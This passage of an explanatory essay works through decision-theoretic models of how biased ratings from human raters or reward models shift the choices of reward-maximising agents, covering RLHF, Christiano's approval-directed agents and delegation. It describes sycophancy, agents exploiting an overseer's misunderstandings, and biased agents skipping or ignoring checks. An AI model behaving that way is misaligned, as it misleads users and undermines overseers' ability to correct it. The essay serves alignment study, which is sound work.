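# How biased ratings distort the choices of reward-maximising agents

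## Ratings, rewards and expected value

A reward-maximising agent is a decision-maker, usually a computer program, that chooses the action with the highest expected numerical score. The score often depends on human judgement. Chatbot developers, for example, pay people to rate answers and then train the chatbot to give answers that such people would rate highly. If the raters consistently overrate long answers, the training pushes the chatbot towards long answers, whether or not the length helps anyone.

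The overseer is the person, group or program that rates what the agent does. The agent picks an action a while unsure of some facts that affect the result. These facts make up the state of the world, s. The rating R(a,s) is the score the agent receives for action a in state s. An overseer may rate either the action itself or its outcome. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld has modelled this difference formally.

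### Expected value and the scale of ratings

Since the agent does not know the state, it cannot simply look up the best rating. It has to weigh the ratings by how likely each state is. The expected value of an action is the sum, over all states, of the probability of the state times the rating the action would get there:

EV(a) = Σ P(s) · R(a,s)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected value with somebody deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The chance of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whether or not it rains, because the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. Taking it therefore has an expected value of 5 and leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

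The entry then changes the values of the three outcomes to 8, 4 and 2 without changing their order, so walking dry and unencumbered is still best and getting wet is still worst. Leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected value, 4.4 against 4 for taking it. An overseer who ranks every outcome correctly can therefore still lead the agent to the wrong choice by misjudging how much better one outcome is than another.

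Multiplying every value by the same positive number and then adding the same constant to each does not change which action has the highest expected value. For example, doubling the original umbrella values and adding 3 raises the expected values from 5 and 4 to 13 and 11.

| Values | Take umbrella (rain / dry) | Leave umbrella (rain / dry) | Expected value: take | Expected value: leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
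| Original | 5 / 5 | 0 / 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Same order, other distances | 4 / 4 | 2 / 8 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Original, doubled, plus 3 | 13 / 13 | 3 / 23 | 13 | 11 |

A utility scale has no natural zero or unit, so a rating of 7 means nothing on its own. The choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between ratings.

The formula assumes that the agent's choice does not change the probability of the states. Where that assumption fails, decision theorists disagree about which probabilities belong in the sum. In the textbook case, the numbers come from the walker's own preferences, so there is little room for them to be mistaken. The agent, however, acts on numbers supplied by an overseer.

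### Noise and bias

Raters make two kinds of error. Noise varies from one rating to the next with no consistent direction, as when a rater misreads a sentence or clicks the wrong box. Bias shifts ratings in a consistent direction. Suppose an answer deserves a 6, and individual ratings scatter around that with a standard deviation of 2. The average of 100 independent ratings has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the average of 10,000 has one of 0.02. If the raters also lean one point too high, the average converges on 7 instead of 6 as more ratings are added.

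An agent that maximises expected ratings averages out noise before any ratings are given, because positive and negative noise cancel in the expectation, but bias remains. An agent that picks the highest of many noisy ratings already given is worse off, because that rating is probably high partly by chance, and bias does not cancel there either.

Leniency is the most familiar rater bias, and medical examiners have long studied it as the hawk-dove effect, in which hawks mark harshly and doves leniently. *Exploration of a possible relationship between examiner stringency and personality factors* separates an examiner's steady tendency to mark high or low from the more random variation that depends on the particular rater, candidate and occasion. The steady tendency can be large. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, analysed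 a British clinical examination in which two examiners watched each encounter simultaneously and marked it independently. Across 10,145 candidates and 1,259 examiners, differences in leniency accounted for 12% of the variance the model assigned to candidates, stations and examiners, and differences between candidates accounted for about 87%. Correcting the marks for leniency would have reversed the result for roughly 4% of candidates, most of whom had failed and would have passed.

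Sciberras, Klimek and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of pairing in examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, studied a European anaesthesiology examination from 2021 to 2023 and found that examiners' leniency had a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 1.13 for candidates' ability. In other examinations, the influence of leniency can be much larger relative to ability. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* describes a 2008 study of a communication skills test in which examiner leniency explained 44% of the variability in scores and students' ability only 10.3%.

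An examiner's leniency can act as bias or as noise, depending on which marks are averaged. It biases the average of that examiner's own marks, however many there are. In an average over many examiners drawn at random, it behaves like noise, because strict and lenient examiners partly offset each other. This wider averaging does not remove shared bias, an error that all or most raters make in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the conditions under which people rate can produce such an error, because raters who work in the same conditions may drift in the same direction, and that quality checks that look for disagreement among them then miss it.

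### Length and agreement

Raters plausibly share a bias towards long answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) gives two possible explanations. People may be rewarding informative answers, which happen to be longer, or they may like length itself. Tired or unmotivated raters who cannot easily judge the content may also treat length as a sign of quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published findings that longer answers are over-represented among those that people chose.

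Raters' preference for longer text is well attested, but its size is harder to establish, and there is no agreed estimate of how much of it is error. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones and contained markers of politeness almost equally often. *JudgmentBench* (2026) shows why the error is difficult to isolate. In its original pairs, the longer text was also the better one, by construction, in 99.3% of cases, and human judges picked the better one 66.9% of the time. The researchers then reversed which text was longer and had returning judges compare the pairs again. This still did not separate a bias for length from a sound preference for content, because a longer text may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting a text to a target length may also change its quality.

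There is less doubt that a preference for agreement is an error, at least where the facts are clear. Raters tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs, which Shah and colleagues connect with egocentric bias, the habit of treating one's own view as the standard. The corresponding fault in a chatbot is sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines as a tendency to affirm the user's stated or implied position even when that conflicts with accuracy or sound judgement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who examined existing human comparison data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's views.

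These biases affect ratings in different ways. A lenient examiner adds roughly the same amount to every candidate's mark. A preference for length adds more to longer answers, and the effect of a preference for agreement depends on what the person asking believes.

### How ratings reach an agent

In a simple setup, the overseer scores each act and the agent receives that score directly as its reward. This works when there are few acts or when judging them takes little effort. A chatbot in training may produce far more answers than developers can pay people to read, so they usually put a second program between the overseer and the agent.

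That program is a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to predict ratings and then supplies the rewards for training the agent. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes the version common for chatbots, which takes a query and a response and returns a single number for how helpful the response is. Shah and colleagues describe reward modelling as a cheap approximation to an expensive oversight signal. They add that developers can now also prompt a language model to do the judging.

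The human judgements are usually comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on each. The standard way of turning comparisons into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. As Shapira and colleagues write it, the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ for the same query is

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

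and r is the score the reward model assigns. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same amount to every answer to a query changes nothing, and the zero point is as arbitrary here as it was for the umbrella.

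This procedure does not distinguish good reasons for preferring an answer from bad ones. If raters choose a flattering answer over an equally good blunt one 73% of the time, the best-fitting score for the flattering answer is one point higher. A further step, usually reinforcement learning, adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) towards high scores. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

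A reward model can also have errors that its raters do not share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judges on answers altered to contain particular flaws, including jargon and vagueness, and found that the models' preference rates differed systematically from the human ones. The direction of the error also varies between models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems, where a correct solution remains correct when padded with extra words. An older model rewarded the padding, while some recent ones had overcorrected and penalised it. The reward model is the overseer for an agent trained against it, and its bias consists of whatever remains of the raters' bias plus whatever the fitting has added.

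### Approval-directed agents and reward engineering

In a December 2014 essay, reproduced in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent whose whole purpose is to do what an overseer would rate highly. The idea has a separate history from training on human judgement, which is now routine. In Christiano's example, an agent called Arthur estimates the rating that a human called Hugh would give each possible action if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then follows the rule "Take the action with the highest expected rating."

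Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as an alternative to agents that pursue goals of their own. An agent with a slightly wrong goal might work against its makers and hide the fact. But if Hugh, the overseer, were apathetic and judged everything superficially, Christiano thought that Arthur, the approval-directed agent, would merely be careless and somebody would notice. The drawback is that Arthur does nothing cleverer than Hugh can recognise as good. Christiano hoped to reduce this limitation by giving the hypothetical Hugh more time, more computing power and the help of assistants.

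The essay also considers how Hugh should rate actions, where the gaps between ratings matter again. Arthur is about to drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will hold. Suppose Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to anything else. Driving then has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives, even though a collapse would be far worse than a delay. Hugh ranks the two actions correctly whether or not the bridge will hold, but his ratings penalise needless caution as heavily as a fatal crossing. Christiano proposes that Hugh either judge the action by what was knowable beforehand or make the ratings reflect how good or bad the outcomes are. For example, if Hugh gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.999 for staying put, Arthur stays.

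Christiano also saw a danger in biased ratings. Hugh might rate some actions highly because he fails to understand them, and an agent that maximises his approval might find and take those actions. Christiano proposed applying the approval rule inside the agent too, so that each step of Arthur's reasoning, including any search for Hugh's mistakes, would need Hugh's approval. This helps only to the extent that Hugh judges small steps better than large ones, because a bias that affects both would also distort Arthur's reasoning.

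He later stated the difficulty in a more general form under the name "reward engineering", which he took from Daniel Dewey. In Arbital's *Reward engineering* he used the phrase for research that replaces a hard-to-optimise objective with a more convenient proxy defined by machine learning. An agent acts, an evaluator turns the record of its actions into a reward between 0 and 1, and training makes the agent maximise that reward. The evaluator can call on a second agent that is smarter than the first and makes good decisions. The overseer's problem is to design the evaluation so that the best strategy for the agent in training is also to make good decisions.

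If a grader knows more than the trainee about what is good, and its estimates are free of consistent error, then predicting its grade amounts to predicting what is good. Choosing the smarter agent as grader guarantees neither condition. A grader may be wiser in general and still know less about the particular act it is grading. In Christiano's own counterexample, the trainee has copied a picture with small changes. The trainee knows which picture it used, but the grader would have to search through every picture in existence to find out.

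To state the problem of bias exactly, average the noise out of the ratings and split what remains into two parts:

R(a,s) = V(a,s) + b(a,s)

V is the true value, the score the overseer would give with full information and no error. The bias b is the consistent part of the error. V is defined relative to the overseer, not by what is good in itself, and the definition still requires a choice about how long the overseer gets to think. Christiano observed that a person who thought about a question for a very long time might end up with different priorities, and he preferred to ask what Hugh, the human overseer in his example, would say after a few hours.

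The agent receives R and never V, so it maximises the expected value of V + b. If b is the same constant for every rating, it does not change which action has the highest expected rating. But if b adds enough to the ratings of one action, it can put that action ahead in every state, and the agent then takes it whatever it believes about the world.

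## Which biases change the choice

In this example, an agent has written a report and must either send it or hold it for checking. The report is either sound or flawed, and the agent does not know which. Sending is worth 10 if the report is sound and 0 if it is flawed. Holding is worth 4 if the report is sound, because the check only delays it, and 6 if it is flawed, because the check catches the flaw. The agent chooses once, and its choice does not affect whether the report is sound. Choices that affect the state or the number of ratings need separate treatment.

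Let p be the agent's probability that the report is sound. The expected value of sending is 10p, and the expected value of holding is 4p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 2p. Sending is better when 10p > 6 − 2p, so an agent with unbiased ratings sends when p exceeds 0.5.

This threshold depends only on the gaps between the two actions. Holding a sound report wastes 6 points, and so does sending a flawed one. The agent should send when p exceeds

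(cost of wrongly sending) / (cost of wrongly sending + cost of wrongly holding) = 6 / (6 + 6) = 0.5

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this formula for classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes. He noted that a table of two actions and two states holds four numbers but has essentially one degree of freedom for decisions. Two overseers can therefore fill in very different tables and still produce agents that behave identically. Whether a bias matters depends on how it changes the gaps.

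### Biases that cancel

As the umbrella example showed, adding the same constant to every rating or multiplying every rating by the same positive number doesn't change the agent's choice. A lenient overseer and a strict one therefore produce agents that make the same choices, as long as each overseer is equally lenient or strict about everything.

The bias can also vary with the state, as long as it is the same for every action. Perhaps the overseer enjoys reading a sound report and gives 3 extra points whenever the report turns out to be sound, whether the agent sent it or held it. Sending then scores 13 or 0 and holding scores 7 or 6. Each action's expected rating has risen by 3p, so the comparison between them is unchanged. In general, if the bias is some amount c(s) that depends only on the state, then

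Σ P(s) · [V(a,s) + c(s)] = Σ P(s) · V(a,s) + Σ P(s) · c(s)

and the last sum is the same for every action. The size of the bias is irrelevant here. The overseer could add 1,000 points for a sound report and the agent would behave as before.

Elkan discusses a table with an error of this kind, although he draws a different lesson from it. The table came with a German dataset of loan applications and lists what each decision costs the bank. Refusing a loan costs 0 if the customer would have defaulted and 1 if they would have repaid. Granting one costs 5 if the customer defaults and 0 if they repay. Elkan objects that a refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever the customer is, so both entries for refusing should be equal. The table counts a missed profit as a cost but does not measure the other entries from the same baseline. Anyone who uses it to compare the bank's results across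 groups of customers will get the wrong totals.

However, the lending decisions stay the same. Subtracting 1 from both entries for customers who would repay gives a consistent table, in which refusing a loan always costs 0, and granting one costs 5 if the customer defaults and earns 1 if the customer repays. With either table, the bank should lend when the chance of repayment exceeds five in six.

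Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proved that this list of harmless changes is complete. His setting is game theory, where a player looks for the best response to what the other players do. The result carries over if the agent is the player and the state is the opponent's move. Tewolde considered every way of altering a table of payoffs cell by cell, where the new number may depend on the old number and on the cell it sits in. The only alterations that preserve the best responses in every table, at every belief about the opponent, multiply all of the player's payoffs by one positive constant and add an amount that depends only on the opponent's move. For an overseer, this means that the harmless ratings are those of the form

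R(a,s) = k · V(a,s) + c(s), with k greater than 0

Any other consistent distortion of this cell-by-cell kind will change the agent's choice in some decision, at some belief.

A bias that is not on Tewolde's list need not change the agent's choice in the decision it faces. *Best Response Equivalence* (Morris and Ui, 2003) gives an example with three actions and three states. The first action pays 1, −1 or −2 depending on the state, the second always pays 0, and the third pays −2, −1 or 1. Doubling all the first action's payoffs is not on Tewolde's list, because it stretches one action's payoffs and leaves the others alone, but it does not change the best choice at any belief. The first action still beats the second whenever it did before, because doubling a number does not change whether it is above 0, and whenever the first action beats the second, the third is worth less than 0. If the second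 action became unavailable, the agent would have to compare the first and third directly, and the doubling could change its choice. An overseer who exaggerates both the merits and the faults of one action can therefore do no harm for a long time and then cause mistakes when the options change.

### Offsets and weights

An offset on a single action does not cancel. If the overseer rates sending d points too high in both states, the agent sends when 10p + d is greater than 6 − 2p, which means when

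p > (6 − d) / 12

With d = 2, the threshold falls from one half to one third. An agent that gives the report a 40% chance of being sound will now send it, although sending is worth 4 and holding 5.2. Only the difference between the offsets matters, so an overseer who overrates sending by 5 and holding by 3 has the same effect. If d is negative, the threshold rises and the agent holds too many reports.

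When an agent chooses between a long answer and a short one, raters' preference for long answers adds points to the long one largely regardless of the truth of the matter. A preference for agreement does the same for the agreeing answer if the agent already knows what the user thinks. If the agent does not know the user's opinion, that opinion is part of the state, and the same answer gains points in some states and not in others.

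Another common distortion exaggerates how much is at stake in some states. Suppose the overseer multiplies the true value by a positive weight w(s), which is 3 when the report is sound and 1 when it is flawed. Sending then scores 30 if the report is sound and 0 if it is flawed, while holding scores 12 if it is sound and 6 if it is flawed. The agent sends when 30p is greater than 12p + 6(1 − p), or when p exceeds 0.25.

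A change in the agent's beliefs would have done the same thing. The expected rating of an action is Σ P(s) · w(s) · V(a,s). Dividing this by the sum of P(s) · w(s) over all states, which is the same for every action, turns it into an ordinary expected value with new probabilities:

Q(s) = P(s) · w(s) / Σ P(t) · w(t)

where t runs over all the states. An agent with a probability of 0.25 for a sound report and a weight of 3 on that state behaves exactly like an unbiased agent with a probability of 0.5. In terms of odds, the weight multiplies 1 to 3 by 3 and makes them even.

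Elkan's theorem about training data gives the same answer. If developers cut the number of negative training examples to a third, a classifier that says "yes" when the probability of a positive case is above 0.5 can learn to say "yes" above 0.25 instead. Elkan thought that changing the number of negative examples had little effect on the standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods he examined. He recommended estimating the probabilities from the unaltered training data and then calculating the best decision explicitly.

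If the overseer weights sound reports w times as heavily as flawed ones, the agent sends a report when p, the probability that it is sound, exceeds 1/(1 + w). With a weight of 100, that threshold is about 1%. It never reaches zero, because a positive weight changes the size of the score difference between sending and holding a report but not which option scores higher. Holding a flawed report still scores higher than sending it, so an agent that is sure enough of the flaw will hold the report. An agent that knows for certain whether the report is sound makes no mistakes.

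When there are only two actions, a small offset has the same effect as a weight. With d = 2, sending a sound report scores 8 points more than holding it, and holding a flawed report scores 4 points more than sending it. Without the offset, both gaps are 6 points. The agent therefore acts as though sound reports mattered twice as much as flawed ones, and a weight of 2 gives the same threshold of one third. The gap for flawed reports disappears when d reaches 6 and reverses beyond that, and no positive weight can have either effect.

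Decision theorists call the weighted case state-dependent utility, where the value of an outcome depends on the state in which it occurs. Health insurance is a standard example, because money may have a different value to a person who is ill. Someone who buys generous cover may expect to fall ill or may care more about having money when ill, and an observer can't tell which from the purchase alone. Likewise, an observer who sees only that the agent sends doubtful reports can't tell whether it is too optimistic about them or whether its ratings exaggerate the benefit of sending sound ones.

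In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) proposed a way to separate a person's probabilities from the value they place on outcomes. Their theory uses both the person's actual preferences and those the person would have under a hypothetical set of probabilities for the states, and it requires the two to be consistent. The corresponding test for an agent deciding whether to send a report is to stipulate a 30% chance that the report is sound and see whether the agent sends it. If it does, its ratings favour sending. If it holds the report under the stipulated 30% but sends it when it judges the chance itself, its own probability must be higher than 30%. The test would not show whether the ratings contained a weight or a small offset, since both can produce the same threshold.

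### When beliefs stop mattering

An overseer who overrates sending by 7 points scores it 17 if the report is sound and 7 if it is flawed, while holding still scores 4 or 6. Sending has the higher rating in both states, and the formula puts the threshold at −1/12, which every probability exceeds. The agent therefore sends even when it gives the report only a 10% chance of being sound. At that probability, sending has a true expected value of 1 and holding has 5.8, so the agent loses an expected 4.8 points.

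This is dominance: one action scores higher than another in every state, so no belief can favour the other. To find how large an offset has to be in general, define the shortfall of action a in state s as the amount by which the best alternative beats it there:

shortfall(a,s) = max V(a′,s) − V(a,s), taking the maximum over the other actions a′

If the offset difference d is greater than the largest shortfall in any state, the agent always takes a. In every state s, V(a,s) + d is then greater than V(a′,s) for every alternative a′. Each action's expected rating is an average of its ratings across states, weighted by the same probabilities for every action, so a also has the highest expected rating.

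A smaller offset does not guarantee this. If d is less than the largest shortfall, an alternative still beats a in some state after the offset, and an agent certain of being in that state would take the alternative. If d equals the largest shortfall, an agent certain of being in the state where that shortfall occurs would be indifferent. Sending a flawed report falls short by 6 and sending a sound one does not fall short, so the offset has to exceed 6. Elkan states the matching rule for tables of costs: if one action costs at least as much as another whatever the true class, it is optimal never to take the first.

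The condition depends only on the worst state, however unlikely that state is. Suppose there is also a small chance that the report contains confidential material, in which case sending it is worth −90 and holding it is worth 6. The largest shortfall is now 96, so an offset of 7 no longer dominates. An agent otherwise sure that the report is merely flawed will hold it once the chance of confidential material exceeds 1 in 90. Ratings that reflect how bad the worst outcomes are therefore give some protection against bias, even when those outcomes are improbable.

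In practice, a smaller offset can also make the agent's beliefs irrelevant, because the agent may never have enough evidence to be certain. If its probability that the report is sound never falls below 0.1, any offset above 4.8 makes it send every time. The agent then behaves as it would under full dominance, but stronger evidence could still change its choice.

A much smaller bias can make the agent never choose an action. For example, suppose the agent has a third option, sending the report with a warning that nobody has checked it, which is worth 7 if the report is sound and 4 if it is flawed. With unbiased ratings, this is the best choice when p is between 0.4 and about 0.57, but it never leads the better of the other two by more than half a point. If the overseer rates it one point too low, the agent never chooses it, whatever it believes. Sending without a warning then scores higher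 only if the report is sound, and holding scores higher only if it is flawed, but at every belief at least one of them has a higher expected rating than sending with a warning. Small biases can most easily rule out intermediate options like this one, because they are best over a narrow range of beliefs and by a small margin.

Dominance also removes any reason for the agent to gather evidence about the state. Evidence is valuable to an expected-value maximiser because it might lead to a different choice. If sending has the higher rating in every state, the agent will send whatever a check shows, so its expected rating is the same whether or not it checks. It will therefore decline a check that has any drawback, even a minute of delay, and ignore the result if it receives one anyway. An agent that was unsure of the bias in its own ratings could still have a use for evidence about those ratings.

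Biased ratings can make an agent undervalue evidence even when they don't make the evidence worthless to it. With unbiased ratings and an even chance that the report is sound, sending and holding the report each have an expected value of 5. If the agent could find out for certain whether the report is sound, it would send a sound report for 10 and hold a flawed one for 6, averaging 8, so the knowledge is worth 3. An agent with an offset of 4 expects a rating of 9 from sending straight away and 10 from finding out first, so it values the same knowledge at only 1, although the true benefit is still 3.

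### How much a bias can cost

However the bias arises, there is a limit to the loss it can cause in a single choice. Let a be the action the agent takes and a* the one with the highest true expected value. The agent took a because it had at least as high an expected rating:

E[V(a)] + E[b(a)] ≥ E[V(a*)] + E[b(a*)]

Here E is the expectation over states, using the agent's probabilities. Rearranging gives

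E[V(a*)] − E[V(a)] ≤ E[b(a)] − E[b(a*)]

The expected loss is at most the overseer's bias towards the chosen action minus its bias towards the best one. If the only bias is an offset of d on one action, the loss cannot exceed d. If the bias is never more than e points in either direction, the loss cannot exceed 2e, and it reaches that limit only when the overseer overrates the chosen action by e and underrates the best one by e. Adding more actions does not raise these limits, but it gives the agent more chances to find an action with a large bias.

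The loss also cannot exceed the largest shortfall, since no choice can be worse than that. For example, an offset of 100 on sending does no more damage than an offset of 7, because the agent sends every report with either offset.

The table summarises these results for the choice between sending and holding. The third and fourth columns assume even starting odds. The third gives how many times more probable the evidence must be under a flawed report than under a sound one before the agent stops favouring sending. The fourth gives how much reward the agent would give up to know the state.

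| Offset on sending | Agent sends when p exceeds | Strength of evidence needed to hold | Value of knowing the state, to the agent | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 11 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 7 | always sends | no evidence is enough | 0 | 6 |

With offsets below 6, the largest loss occurs just above the agent's threshold. An agent with an offset of 2 that gives the report slightly more than a one-in-three chance of being sound will send it and lose almost 2 points. The loss shrinks as the probability rises, and above 0.5 there is none because sending is the right choice. A bias can only cause a mistake when the true difference between the actions is smaller than the bias.

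These losses are averages. An agent with an offset of 2 that sends at p = 0.4 loses 1.2 points on average, but it loses 6 if the report turns out to be flawed. The calculation also assumes the agent's probabilities are correct, and mistaken beliefs can add further losses.

In tasks with many steps, an error that is small compared with the final reward can be large compared with the agent's reward per step. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives an example in which a small reward for reaching an intermediate stage makes the agent stay there forever, which gives it the lowest possible average reward.

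### Biased agents that know more

A person deciding whether to rely on a biased agent has to compare it with the alternative, which is often making a less informed choice themselves. Suppose the overseer of the report has even odds and no way to find out more. Acting alone, the overseer averages 5 points. An agent that knows whether the report is sound averages 8 with any offset below 6, because it never has to choose under doubt. Above 6, it sends everything and averages 5, the same as the overseer acting alone.

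When an agent has weaker evidence, a smaller bias can change its choice. For example, a test might leave an agent with a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2, equally often. Without bias, the agent sends in the first case and holds in the second, averaging 6.8. Any offset above 3.6 makes it send in both.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a general method for making this comparison. In its examples, a principal, Alice, decides whether to delegate a decision to Bob, who knows more but has different values. Each one's expected loss is the sum of the points lost through mistakes, weighted by the probability of each mistake. A mistake is accepting a gamble that turns out badly or refusing one that would have turned out well. If Alice and Bob would face the same decisions, Alice should delegate when Bob's expected loss is no greater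 than hers.

In the first example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 points for Alice, with equal probability. She gets the contents if she opens it and nothing if she leaves it shut. The contents average 2 points, so she opens it. Bob first sees one of the two amounts that are not in the box, which leaves him with two possibilities. But he values opening the box either 4 points more or 3 points less than Alice does, with equal probability. This constant offset applies only to opening the box, because he still values leaving it shut at 0. If it applied to both actions, it would cancel out when he compares them.

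Alice's expected loss is 20/12 and Bob's is 21/12, so she should decide for herself. Herrmann and colleagues also calculate a net score that gives credit for correct decisions. They print 32/12 as the total for Bob's correct decisions, but the cases they list add up to 43/12. Alice has the higher net score with either total.

Either of Bob's two offsets removes his advantage over Alice. With no offset, he would open the box except when he knew that it held either −5 or 3. His expected loss would be 16/12, a third of a point less than Alice's because of his extra knowledge. With an offset of +4, he always opens the box, as Alice does, and has the same loss. The worst average he can face is −1, so his evidence is too weak to overcome the offset. Opening is still not dominant, because its largest shortfall is 5, which exceeds the offset. With an offset of −3, he refuses the box whenever it might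 contain −5, and his loss rises to 22/12. Delegating to Bob benefits Alice only when his offset is between about −1.5 and +1.

Their second example replaces the offset with a distorted scale. The box now holds −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars with equal probability. The average is −12.50, so Alice leaves it shut. Bob again sees one of the amounts that are not in the box, but he responds to the square root of each sum, so he treats losing 400 as losing 20 and winning 225 as winning 15. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should delegate even if she has to pay Bob 50 dollars. Their list of cases does not support this if Alice wants the most money on average. Bob's choices bring in about 23 dollars before the fee, so she should hire him for less than that but leave the box shut if he charges 50. The example still shows that hiring someone with a badly distorted scale for what he knows can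 be worthwhile if the fee is low enough.

Delegating every possible decision has much stricter requirements. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, given a sufficiently varied set of possible actions, it is rational for Alice to delegate every decision to Bob only if she would come to share his preferences between actions once she learned what he believes and values. An offset fails this test because, however small it is, the true difference between the actions will be smaller in some decision, and the offset will then produce the wrong choice. Delegating a particular kind of decision is less demanding, since it requires only that the agent do better on average across the decisions likely to come up.

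They also consider what they call reach. An agent may have options that its principal lacks, and sufficiently good options can make up for a lot of bias. But an agent with more options may also have worse ones, so greater reach can make delegation more or less attractive.

### Rating scales with a ceiling

Adding a constant to every rating is harmless only if the scale has room for it. Many scales do not, and Christiano's design for reward engineering limited the reward to a range from 0 to 1. Suppose an overseer rates on a scale from 0 to 10, and the agent chooses between a certain 6.5 and an even gamble between 10 and 4. The gamble is the better choice because it is worth 7 on average. If the overseer rates everything 2 points too high, the certain outcome scores 8.5. The gamble's worse result scores 6, but its better result stays at 10, the top of the scale. The gamble then averages 8,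 so the agent takes the certain outcome.

The overseer is equally lenient about both actions, but the ceiling removes the extra points from the best outcome and leaves them on all the others. The constant bias therefore becomes one that depends on both the action and the state. In this example, any leniency above 1 point reverses the choice. The agent loses half a point, which is within the limit derived above, since the ratings overstate the certain outcome by 2 points and the gamble by 1 point on average.

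Leniency with a ceiling makes an agent too cautious, because it hides how good the best outcomes are. Strictness with a floor has the opposite effect. For example, an agent might choose between a certain 3.5 and an even gamble between 6 and 0, which averages 3. If the overseer takes 2 points off everything but cannot go below 0, the certain outcome scores 1.5 and the gamble averages 2, so the agent gambles.

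The same distortion affects the agent with the report. Sending a sound report already scores the maximum of 10, so leniency raises every rating except that one. With 2 extra points, sending scores 10 if the report is sound and 2 if it is not, while holding scores 6 or 8. The probability of soundness above which the agent sends the report rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and with 4 extra points it rises to 0.75. With 6 extra points, sending scores 10 or 6, and holding scores 10 in both cases. Holding is then always at least as good as sending, so the agent never sends a report unless it is certain that the report is sound. On a scale with no upper limit, the same leniency would raise every rating equally and leave the agent's choice unchanged.

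A floor at 0 also prevents the overseer from expressing how bad some outcomes are. Sending a flawed report is worth 0, so sending one that contains confidential material cannot score lower, and the agent never receives the −90 that would have protected it against a large offset. The ratings are wrong even if the overseer's judgement is perfect. A wider scale would solve this if the overseer leaves room at both ends for outcomes better or worse than any seen so far.

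## Rating the action or rating the outcome

So far, the overseer has known whether the report was sound when rating the agent's decision. Suppose the overseer instead rates the decision before anyone finds out. The rating then has to depend on how likely the overseer thinks the report is to be sound. An overseer who thinks that chance is 70% rates sending the report at 0.7 × 10 = 7 and holding it at 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6.

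The agent may have read the report more closely and put the chance at only 20%. By its own estimate, sending is worth 2 and holding 5.6. It sends anyway, because it will receive 7 for sending and 4.6 for holding whatever the report contains. The overseer has no bias towards sending and values all four outcomes correctly, but the rewards depend on its forecast instead of the agent's. Judged by the agent's probabilities, the overseer rates sending 5 points too high and holding 1 point too low.

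An overseer who waits for the result gives 10 or 0 for sending and 4 or 6 for holding. The agent then uses its own forecast and holds the report. The overseer should therefore wait only when the agent is the better forecaster. According to Herrmann and colleagues, even a principal who shares the agent's values and faces the same problems should hand over every decision only if it is ready to defer completely to the agent's expectations, a condition they call total trust.

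Results often arrive too late to use in training an agent. A research programme, for example, may take 40 years to succeed or fail. When results do arrive in time, an overseer can rate them, and so can reward a cure for a disease without knowing how to find one. But an overseer who looks only at results also rewards methods that they would have rejected if asked beforehand.

Developers can combine the two kinds of rating. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner discussed MONA, a training method that adds them together at each step. The outcome reward is often zero for an intermediate plan, because the plan has achieved nothing yet. The approval reward mostly reflects the overseer's view of the step's long-term impact. The agent therefore relies on its own forecasts of immediate results and on the overseer's forecasts of distant ones.

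### Oesterheld's model

An overseer's method of evaluation can replace the agent's, just as a forecast can. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) worked out when this happens. He considered two theories that use different probabilities to calculate expected value. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each state given that the agent takes the action, so an action can gain value by being evidence of a good state. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. The theories can give different results when an action is evidence about something it cannot affect.

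Oesterheld represents a single decision with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one item to another means the first can affect the second. The history of the world includes a past that can affect the agent's action, A, and a future that A can affect. Any part of this history can affect O, what the overseer observes of the world. The reward, R, depends on A, O and the overseer's private information, written here as K. The overseer also knows everything the agent knows.

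The overseer's reward is an estimate of V, the value of the history that results. An evidential overseer computes

r = E[V | a, o, k]

which is the expected value given that the agent took action a, and that the overseer observed o and privately knows k. A causal overseer computes

r = E[V | do(a), o, k]

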